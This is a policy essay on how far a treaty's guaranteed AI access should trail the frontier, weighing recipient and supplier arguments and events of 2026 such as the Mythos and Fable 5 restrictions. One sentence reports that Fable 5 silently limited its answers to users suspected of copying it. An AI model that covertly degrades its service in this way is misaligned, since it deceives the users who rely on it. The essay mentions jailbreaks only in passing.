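# How Far Behind the Frontier Guaranteed AI Access Should Trail

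## What a capability lag is and why an access guarantee must set one

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence rest on a trade between states. One state, the recipient, agrees not to develop the most capable AI models. In return, it gains the right to use models built by developers in another state, the supplier. The term "supplier" also covers those developers where they act under that state's rules. An access guarantee is the supplier's binding promise that the recipient may use models of a stated standard for a stated period. Because developers keep replacing their best models with better ones, the promise must also set a capability lag, which is how far the recipient's model may trail the best.

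The trade has a nuclear precedent. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech laid the groundwork for a system that combines limits on nuclear weapons with help for civilian nuclear work. O'Keefe (2024) adapted the name for AI in *Chips for Peace*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, modeled two of his four institutions on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The analogy is weak because AI models become outdated much faster than reactors. A nuclear supplier can simply promise a reactor, since one delivered this year will be about as useful next year. An AI model delivered this year will soon be second-rate, so a supplier who promises only "a model" has promised very little.

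### API access, open weights and the three frontiers

A model of this kind is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training on thousands of specialised chips. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes access through a finished application such as ChatGPT, through an API, and through open weights.

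An API, or application programming interface, is a paid connection to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The customer's software sends a request over the internet and gets back only the answer. The developer can record what customers ask, refuse certain requests, slow the service or cut a customer off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model file. Anyone with enough chips can then run, alter and keep the model, and nobody can take it back.

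The choice between model weights and API access decides who bears the risk if the other side breaks the agreement. O'Keefe warns against benefits that would let a recipient "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", and he counts model weights among those assets. API access avoids that risk but exposes the recipient, because the supplier can end it in an afternoon. To go back to building its own models, the recipient would need a data centre before it could start training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

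"The best model" is also ambiguous, because different people can use different models on the same day. The internal frontier is the most capable model that a supplier's developers use inside their own organisations, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable model that any ordinary customer can use through a product or an API. The open-weight frontier is the most capable model whose parameters anyone can download and run. The internal frontier is almost by definition at least as capable as the public one, because a developer can always use the model it sells. The public frontier is usually at least as capable as the open-weight one, because hosting companies can usually sell access to a model that is free to download.

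Government testing shows that the internal and public frontiers differ. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to show their models to the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such arrangements. By then, the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of state-of-the-art models that were not available to customers.

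### What the published proposals offer

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most explicit offer of access in exchange for restraint. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a plain-English treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States and a small group of allies would found the project, which would be modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat and would have at least a short monopoly. MacAskill wants countries outside the project to gain from it, so they have less reason to steal models or to race.

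A country outside the project counts as "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without permission and has not attacked members. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps counted to measure the size of a training run.) Such a country gets "cheap restricted API access", the right to trade in AI products, a share of the project's equity, and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. MacAskill does not say what "restricted" means or specify a lag. His treaty text narrows the offer to models that the project has "chosen to make open-access".

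Under the proposed voting rules, the founders acting together could set every release date, and therefore the actual lag, even if every recipient objected. When to deploy a model is a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, and votes are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52 percent and the other founders hold 15 percent between them, for a total of 67 percent, just above the threshold. All the countries in good standing share 10 percent. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so leaving the lag unspecified is a minor fault, but a state deciding whether to sign would still need to know how long the lag would be.

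O'Keefe asks for something milder. Members of his scheme would regulate frontier development at home, share its benefits, and work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The benefit-sharing is meant to compensate states for the burdens of the other two commitments. The possible benefits he lists include "subsidized access to deployed frontier AI models", help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. "Deployed" most naturally means already on the market. On that reading, recipients would keep up with the public frontier, but nothing would limit how far they trailed the internal frontier. O'Keefe gives no figure for either lag, and he would largely let the receiving states say which benefits they want.

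The main reward in Belfield's scheme is permission to import advanced chips, which goes to states that submit to inspection. His proposed International AI Agency would also promote access through training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good. He comes closest to addressing lag when he compares a US-led allied project to the F-35 fighter programme, whose tiers of partners differ in, among other things, their order of access. But an order of access does not set a maximum lag, since the partner second in line could wait three months or three years.

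*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveys the options without drafting a treaty. Its chapter on access is mostly about reducing cost through cheaper computation, government subsidies and lower prices in poorer countries. The chapter contains no figure for how old a shared model may be, although it mentions that leading companies may withhold their most capable systems when exclusive use gives them an advantage. In their summary of the paper, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe the bargain as access "conditional on adopting common governance frameworks".

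An access agreement has less need of a lag clause if it also stops the frontier from advancing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for everyone, including the United States and China. That limit is a quarter of the compute they estimate was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They suggest "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as one inducement for other states to join, and their main text attaches no lag to it. Under such a ban the frontier would stay more or less still, so a recipient who waited out a six-month delay would then have access to everything available. Under MacAskill's plan the project keeps building and each new model starts a new delay, so the recipient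 never catches up.

The two training limits also leave recipients in very different positions, because MacAskill's is a thousand times higher. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so under MacAskill's limit a country in good standing could run a training job fifty times that size without permission. Access to a supplied model would be worth having only if the model were better than what the country could build under the limit.

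As of mid-October 2026, no treaty in force was known to contain a lag clause. Agreements to limit frontier AI are still only proposals, and Finke observes that early work on them concentrated on the restrictions and gave little attention to how they would end. Access guarantees seem to have received little attention too. Existing arrangements and plans are looser. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the American AI Export Program, which offers partner countries financing and a place for their companies alongside American AI products. G7 leaders have discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced US models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Such access lasts only as long as the supplier likes. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites press reports that the White House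 blocked British officials from testing advanced American models in 2026 and then reversed itself.

### An invented clause

If negotiators filled the gap with a single line giving the recipient "access to the best model, six months after release", they would still have to define almost every word in it.

A government would be promising access to products that private companies own. In 2024, O'Keefe counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the leading developers, all of them American. If the company with the best model did not want to sell to the recipient, the government would have to compel the sale or offer the second-best model. MacAskill's project would not have this problem because it would own its models. Neither arrangement covers what happens if a developer in a third country takes the lead. "The best" might then mean the world's best, which the supplier cannot deliver,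 or the supplier's best, which is less than the recipient thought it was getting.

"Release" is no clearer. Anthropic planned to give its Mythos model to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The European Commission was still asking for Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. A recipient would argue that a model given to that many organisations has been released and that its six months have begun, while a supplier would answer that no ordinary customer can buy it. OpenAI brought out GPT-5.6 in stages, according to the same report, so that model has at least two possible release dates.

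The clause must also define "access", because a supplier could comply by providing the right model on time but at a price or in a quantity that made it nearly useless to a ministry or a hospital system. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 the free version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro API was limited to 50 requests a day. A year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240, at least a fifth of average annual income per head in low-income countries. "Best" also needs a measure, since one model may lead at programming while another leads at biology.

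Even with all of that settled, a recipient promised a six-month delay would usually be using a model more than six months old. If the supplier's developers release a new best model every four months, with A on 1 January, B on 1 May and C on 1 September, the recipient gets A on 1 July and B on 1 November. On 31 October it still has A, which is ten months old, while ordinary customers have had C for two months. With a delay of *L* months and a gap of *g* months between releases, the recipient's best model is always between *L* and *L* + *g* months old. If developers also use each model internally for *d* months before releasing it, the recipient trails the internal frontier by between *L* + *d* and *L* + *d* + *g* months. With three months of internal use, the recipient in this example would trail the internal frontier by nine to thirteen months.

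If an access guarantee measures the lag from each model's release, the recipient gets no newer models when the supplier chooses to stop releasing them. Suppose C is the last model to go on sale. By 1 March the recipient has C too, so its lag behind the public frontier is zero and the supplier has kept its word. But the developers' own staff may be two or three models ahead. This can happen without bad faith, since MacAskill's project would vote on when to deploy each model and might hold one back for months of safety testing while its own researchers kept using it.

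People who agree that the length of the lag matters disagree about how long it should be. One view, based on the recipient's position, is that the lag must be short, and that a state offered a longer one should refuse the deal and keep its own programme. Suppliers have reasons to want a deliberate delay, long enough to preserve their lead and to let them deal with a new model's dangers before others have it. A third view replaces the delay with a capability ceiling. Recipients would get current models with dangerous abilities in named fields removed or blocked, and these limits would apply however old the model was. Each view has to account for the recipient's outside option, the best AI it could have without an agreement, because a promise of anything worse would give it no reason for restraint.

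## The recipients' case for a short lag or no agreement

Before signing an access guarantee, a government would want to know how much it would lose by relying on an older model. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the losses could be severe. He writes for "middle powers", countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada that have large economies but no frontier AI developer. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht advises them to buy frontier AI abroad because they are very unlikely to succeed in building it. His subject is trade, but his argument about quality applies equally to a treaty that forbids development, because a state that has promised not to build frontier models depends on what suppliers will sell it, just as a state that cannot build them does.

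### Why good AI might not be enough

Leicht argues that AI will make competition so close that small differences in capability decide the outcome. He is responding to his own objection that decent AI may be enough, just as no country makes it a national priority to pay everyone a star's salary even though the best employees outdo average ones.

Companies with weaker models would lose business to rivals with stronger ones. High-frequency traders already pay for enormous infrastructure to save microseconds, and AI developers treat even slight leads as decisive. Leicht expects this kind of competition to spread until the gap between frontier and near-frontier models can hurt an entire national industry.

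People and companies will use AI to produce large volumes of regulatory filings, legal challenges, messages to officials and synthetic media, and a public office without comparable tools could fall too far behind to catch up. Citizens will also expect services as good as those in other countries.

In security, Leicht expects attackers to have models close to the best, through theft, open weights or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). He grants that nobody yet knows whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, but says research consistently finds that more advanced models are better at both attacking and defending, so a country with weaker AI than its attackers is at a disadvantage.

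Leicht offers all this as a bet. He calls the arguments "shrouded in uncertainty" and accepts that some uses may never need the best AI, but he thinks the odds are good enough that a responsible government should not go without it. He also argues in *Cut Off* that falling prices will not solve the problem. A given level of capability gets cheaper quickly, so AI as good as Anthropic's Mythos may cost little next year, but by then competitors will have its successor. The newest models have also been getting more expensive for years.

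In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he asked that any model sold in the United States also be sold in allied countries, a demand precise enough to put in a treaty. Such a clause would allow no lag behind the public frontier but, like O'Keefe's offer of deployed models, would not limit the lag behind the internal frontier.

### What governments asked for in 2026

The European Commission spent much of 2026 trying to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* says the EU wanted to test its own networks and those of European banks, infrastructure operators and technology companies. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed the US government's permission. After Anthropic made an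 offer, the two sides still had to settle how much access the company would get to European systems, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got a version called Mythos 5 in September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this took five months of negotiations, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA received it three months after the first partners. The EU is one of the world's richest blocs, yet these negotiations got access for only one agency. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, had already pointed out that Mythos was not a "one off" and that more such models were coming, so the Commission may have to negotiate again.

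Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, asked instead for a say in the rules. According to Ya Libnan, he said that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should be included in the process, so that countries apply similar controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". A state could be included in this way and still wait months for a model.

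The UAE has otherwise tied itself closely to the United States. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," its ambassador said in May, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). Chatham House describes the general strategy as committing fully to one superpower's ecosystem in exchange for guaranteed access. Even so, when Washington let two Emirati companies buy advanced American chips without a licence in July, the permission was for only about nine months. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US export-control bureau decides otherwise, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

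None of these officials named a maximum lag in months.

### How much parity each reason requires

Leicht's reasons call for different lags. A company needs a model as good as its competitors' models, and most competitors buy theirs at the public frontier. A six-month lag could therefore hurt a software exporter, while a hairdresser or a regional hospital has no foreign rivals. Only a company that competes with an AI developer would have to worry about the internal frontier. The speed of the industry also matters, as Leicht conceded to 80,000 Hours. If a new material takes 24 months to reach production, finding it a few months after a rival may make little difference. He expects those months to matter more as automation shortens product cycles.

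Administrations have the weakest claim to parity. Most filings that reach a ministry come from the country's own residents and companies, who under a lagged guarantee would write them with the same older models. Foreign companies and propagandists could use newer ones. But much of the trouble Leicht describes comes from volume, and an office with a million letters to read probably gains more from a cheap model than from the newest one.

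Defenders need AI tools at least as good as those of their likely attackers. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). If the same gap applied to hacking, a defender with a three-month lag would still have better tools than an attacker using the best Chinese model, while a defender with a twelve-month lag would have worse ones. The defender with the three-month lag would lose that advantage if an attacker stole or jailbroke a current American model.

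Defenders also need time to repair the flaws they find, so getting a model on the same day as the attackers is too late. For this reason, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders before any general release. A recipient can reasonably ask for a model for cyber defence before the public has it. This demands more than Leicht's commercial parity, though only a few organisations would need such early access.

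None of this requires recipients to have models as capable as the supplier's best internal ones, unless the rival or attacker can use those too. The supplier itself is the most likely rival to have that access, and a recipient that fears its supplier is not much safer with a better model running on the supplier's computers.

An older model would be good enough for many national uses. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said that 70 or 80 percent of what enterprises need "is not an extremely large model", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). He gave this rough figure on stage, it concerned size rather than age, and his research council develops small models. But Abu Dhabi's own plans support his point. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026)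 reports that the emirate's government is translating regulations into machine-readable form so that OpenAI's models can help officials with routine checks for permits and certificates, starting with food imports. A model that can do these checks this year will still be able to do them next year.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a similar point about hospitals, power grids and ports, where reliability, operational data and control matter as well as model quality. Leicht and Ball, in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), think middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A ministry that takes two years to deploy a model loses more from its own delay than from a six-month lag in access.

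Leicht could accept all of this, because the share of uses that need the newest model is a poor measure of how much depends on them. If 80 percent of uses can wait but the other 20 percent include defending the banks, a long lag is still dangerous. That supports a short lag in a few fields, but it gives a recipient little reason to reject a deal because its permit office would be six months behind.

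### Refusing the deal and building instead

Some advocates distrust even up-to-date access, because the supplier could take it away. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) says that states without frontier models will fall behind if they avoid American or Chinese ones, but if they rely on them, they risk data theft, worse service, worse terms of trade or a complete cut-off. A related article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, warns that access "can be restricted or withdrawn at any time". This happened in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

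A shorter lag does not address this worry. It may make a cut-off more damaging, since a country will build more of its economy around a better model.

Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They extrapolated these figures, which cover only one run and one cluster, from past growth, and they advise using them with caution. They conclude that pooled resources could produce a frontier model within a few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. The OECD.AI article describes such cooperation as "plausible" but "not guaranteed."

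In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that the whole project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He warns that his computing figures could be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
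| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and repurposed computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Buying one leading cluster a year from 2026 to 2028 at the blueprint's prices would cost about $37 billion, roughly an eighth of what Leicht allows for chips and data centres. He counts everything a leading developer needs, including computing for experiments and for its own coding agents. A coalition that turned down an access guarantee would have to keep building new models for years, so his figure is the better guide to what refusal would cost.

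Some of the blueprint's evidence for feasibility is also weaker than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people born elsewhere who now work in California. They expected five European "gigafactories" to provide more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but Brookings reports that the Commission did not open the tender for them until 30 July 2026. ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026) reports that the EU's latest plan is a €50 billion fund for European AI and quantum computing companies. Even if all of it went to a single AI project, it would cover about 12 percent of Leicht's total.

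Leicht himself expects that "none of this will happen". Governments would have to borrow heavily for a speculative venture. Washington could block the supply of chips, which would come from an American company, so the coalition would have to threaten to withhold the European machines that chipmakers depend on. At first, the coalition's researchers would also need American coding agents. The United States could lure members away with data centres and exemptions from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join.

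On this account, a single middle power gives up very little by promising not to build a frontier model, because it could not have built one anyway. A coalition that makes the same promise gives up a slim chance of building one and whatever bargaining power comes from being able to try.

A smaller project might preserve some of that bargaining power. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model "one or two steps behind the frontier" to keep the market competitive. Leicht thinks such a model would fail as a main strategy. He argues that if the United States withheld its best models, a follower could neither copy them nor make up for their loss. If the United States did not withhold them, importing would be cheaper. He sees a use for a shared model as a fallback if access were cut off. The treaty's training limit would determine whether a signatory could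 keep such a fallback. MacAskill's limit would allow a large model, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's much lower limit would not.

Leicht also proposes a safeguard that involves no domestic model. A recipient would offer American companies cheap power for data centres on its territory in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If the companies broke the contract, the recipient would cut the power. If Washington ordered them to break it, they would have billions of dollars at stake and therefore a reason to lobby against the order. Cutting the power would punish a breach, but the recipient would still have no frontier model.

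## The suppliers' case for a deliberate delay

A supplier may have several reasons to make recipients wait for a new model. Defenders may need time to fix software flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. The developer may need time to test the model for dangers, or may lack the chips to serve everyone at once. The government may want to keep a lead over other states. These reasons justify very different delays. Patching and testing take weeks or a few months, and a chip shortage lasts until someone builds more data centres, but a government's wish to keep a lead has no end date.

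### Patching and testing

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies first, in April 2026, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In a government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (2026), Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the White House originally planned for American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as they could before adversaries had similar tools. He cites estimates that China's leading models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. Once attackers have an equivalent model, withholding the American one protects nobody and leaves the recipient's defenders with worse tools. On those estimates, patching can justify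 a delay of three to eight months at most, and less if the repairs are finished sooner.

The time needed for patching is a poor reason to make a recipient's own defenders wait. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two British government pilots used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were still trying to shorten the time it takes to patch them. If Britain had received the models two months later, that work would have started two months later. A supplier can answer that every additional user is another possible source of leaks, and unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted American models by June. That risk is a reason to start with a few well-protected organisations in each recipient state.

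Leicht points to a less defensible use of the same weeks. An intelligence agency would want to know which unpatched flaws a new model can find so that it can exploit them before anyone repairs them. Leicht is guessing at motives, but Stanciuc reports that US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), have been testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. A flaw that the supplier keeps for spying also stays open in the recipient's systems, and the supplier has no set date for closing it.

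Safety testing has a clearer end. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with safeguards for public use, the company tested those safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total at thousands of hours. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, allows up to 30 days of government access before a developer releases a model to other partners. A draft that Trump rejected in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). These figures are weak evidence of how long testing takes because they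 came out of bargaining, but none of the parties asked for as long as a year.

If the tests find a problem, the delay lasts until the developer fixes it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should pass each new capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Negotiators cannot specify the length of such a delay in advance, but it would usually hold back the supplier's own customers as well. A model that anyone can jailbreak into helping with cyberattacks is nearly as dangerous when sold in the United States as in Germany. Testing therefore lengthens a recipient's lag behind the internal frontier, but it gives the supplier little reason to impose a lag behind the public frontier.

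### Keeping a lead and sharing out chips

When a supplier delays access to preserve a strategic lead, there is no task it can finish that would end the need for the delay. In the preamble to the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. A supplier that wants to stay a year ahead of its recipients must hold back every new model for a year.

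This argument is awkward to use against a state that has promised not to build frontier models, because it has already left the race. The supplier might still worry that a rival will steal the model from a data centre in the recipient's territory, or copy it by distillation. Leicht notes that many countries have not begun to think about securing data centres. But a recipient can reduce these risks by improving its security and checking who its users are, so they justify a delay only until it has done so.

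The supplier may instead want an advantage over the recipient, so that American companies beat German or Japanese ones. Safeguards would neither satisfy that wish nor remove the temptation to use access as leverage. Leicht observes that the Trump administration bundles unrelated issues, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. He does not know when an American government would use its control over frontier models this way, but he is sure that one eventually would. A supplier that values such leverage has a reason to leave the delay undefined, since a fixed lag would remove most of the leverage.

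China, the other likely supplier, may also restrict exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft, open for comment for a month, that would add 40 technologies, including AI models, to its export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of these technologies and require licences for the other 26, and that exporters had to start registering immediately. Until now China's developers have won foreign users largely by publishing their models' weights, so strict rules would leave any state thinking of refusing an American offer with a worse alternative.

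Scarce computing capacity is a more practical reason for delay. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but an AI developer needs more chips for every customer it adds. Anthropic was so short of chips in 2026 that, by Leicht's account, it sought space in the data centres of its rival xAI. American politicians had earlier considered a proposal to give domestic buyers first refusal on American chips. Leicht thinks they might extend the idea to tokens, the small units of text in which developers measure use.

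A shortage limits how much a recipient can use, but it doesn't require a delay, because the supplier could sell each recipient a small quota of the newest model on the day of release. There is some case for a lag, because a given level of capability takes less computing power to provide over time, so the same chips can serve many more people with last year's capability. But the recipient could make that choice itself, using its quota of the newest model to defend banks and an older model in its permit offices. The shortage should ease as data centres open, though Leicht's claim that every chip installed this year makes a fairer distribution more likely in three years suggests that this will take years rather than weeks.

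### The delays of 2026

Anthropic itself imposed the first major restriction of the year. According to Leicht, when it announced Mythos in early April, foreign governments and companies looked for their names on the list of partners and found a limited selection of US corporations. At first, only a few countries, including the UK, could even evaluate the model. OpenAI then restricted its cyber model through a similar programme called Daybreak.

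The June executive order gave the US government a formal part in the process. The director of the NSA decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then offer the government its 30 days of access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access, so the trusted partners may have the model to themselves for any length of time. The order does not mention allied governments.

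Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's account needs some caution because the company was a party to the dispute. Still, the government issued the order even though it had taken part in the testing before launch.

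On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to TechCentral. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Such alignment could involve much more than fixing a jailbreak.

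The controls lasted 18 days, but foreign users waited much longer for Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency got it only in September, and by the end of that month some American organisations had Mythos 5.1.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 government-approved organisations. The government had requested the delay but not ordered it, and OpenAI planned a general release within weeks. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them", among others. Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

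In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished copy of CNBC's report. Outsiders could not easily check who was right. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

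Britain had been among the foreign governments with the best access to American models, because AISI routinely tested them before release. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint, citing Politico. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, Business Standard reports. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

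The administration reversed the request in October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Narayan announced it the next day. The reversal came only about two and a half weeks after the request was first reported. When Bloomberg asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain also regained only the right to test models, which doesn't give its hospitals and companies any models to use.

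### Leicht's forecast of access in stages

In *Cut Off*, written before the June order, Leicht predicted that governments and developers would turn these improvised delays into a regular sequence. A new frontier model might go first to American national security agencies, which could use it to strengthen defences or attack adversaries, or stall its release. The developer would then offer it to trusted defenders, mostly American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones. This stage might be short if the main danger was cyberattacks. Biological risks, or risks from AI agents acting on their own, might add a few weeks.

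Companies that had passed strict identity checks and satisfied American security officials would get access next. Most other people would get the model a few months after its development, but only inside limited products such as chatbots and coding tools, and often without enough tokens to use it well. They would get something like today's unlimited access only after the next generation of models had entered the same sequence.

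On this forecast, a typical recipient would always be about one generation behind in what it could build with an API, even if its citizens could chat with a newer model. A supplier could satisfy a guarantee of "the model" within three months by providing only the chatbot. The guarantee would need separate deadlines for the chatbot and the API, because a ministry needs the API to build the model into its own software.

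The events of 2026 only partly fit Leicht's forecast. GPT-5.6 went to the government and then to approved organisations before any general release, much as Leicht expected. Mythos followed a similar path, and American organisations got access well before European ones. Fable 5, however, was already available to hundreds of millions of people worldwide when the government cut it off, and all of them regained access within three weeks. At least for models with strong safeguards, general access was wider and came sooner than Leicht feared.

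Leicht does not want his forecast to come true, and he thinks governments can shorten the early stages. If companies had already secured their software, and if laboratories that make biological materials screened their orders, the supplier would have less to fear from releasing a new model.

### The cost of unpredictable delay

Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, argues that the June restrictions hurt the United States by wasting time defenders could have spent patching. He would give strong AI tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers got them too. He compares this to open-source software, where public scrutiny exposes flaws but eventually makes everyone safer. He assumes that AI helps defenders more than attackers. If attackers can exploit a newly found flaw faster than most organisations can install the patch, a period of restricted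 access does more good than he suggests.

His other argument is about trust, and it holds whichever side AI favours. The United States wants allies to adopt American AI and reject China's. Ferren thinks they will refuse if a developer can secretly weaken a model or the government can withdraw it without warning. Both had just happened. On 11 June, Anthropic apologised after users learned that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to people suspected of trying to copy it, and the export controls followed a day later. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

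Ferren accepts that some restrictions are necessary and wants tighter limits on China's access to chips. He asks officials and developers to decide on restrictions together, openly and consistently.

In September, the administration defended the request about AISI. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. According to Mint, the official said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A government does have a duty to protect its own systems first, but the claim of a consistent policy is hard to believe because the administration had not published its framework and dropped the request within weeks.

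A better defence is that allies have complained without leaving. On 15 November, the UAE and other partners signed an American-led declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from theft and illicit transfer, at a ceremony that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia also attended. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) mentions no promise of models in return. Allies may have stayed because they have no better supplier, or the harm that Ferren warns about may be slow to appear, since a government that starts looking for another supplier today will take years to move its systems.

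Even so, unpredictability seems to have hurt the supplier more than delay did. The June cut-off lasted 18 days, shorter than both the six-month lag in the invented clause and the 30 days in the executive order. It caused so much alarm because in one evening people lost a model they were already using. Under a 60-day delay announced before the model's release abroad, foreign users would have waited longer but had nothing taken from them. A supplier that wants time for patching and testing could therefore publish a fixed delay and lose fairly little credibility.

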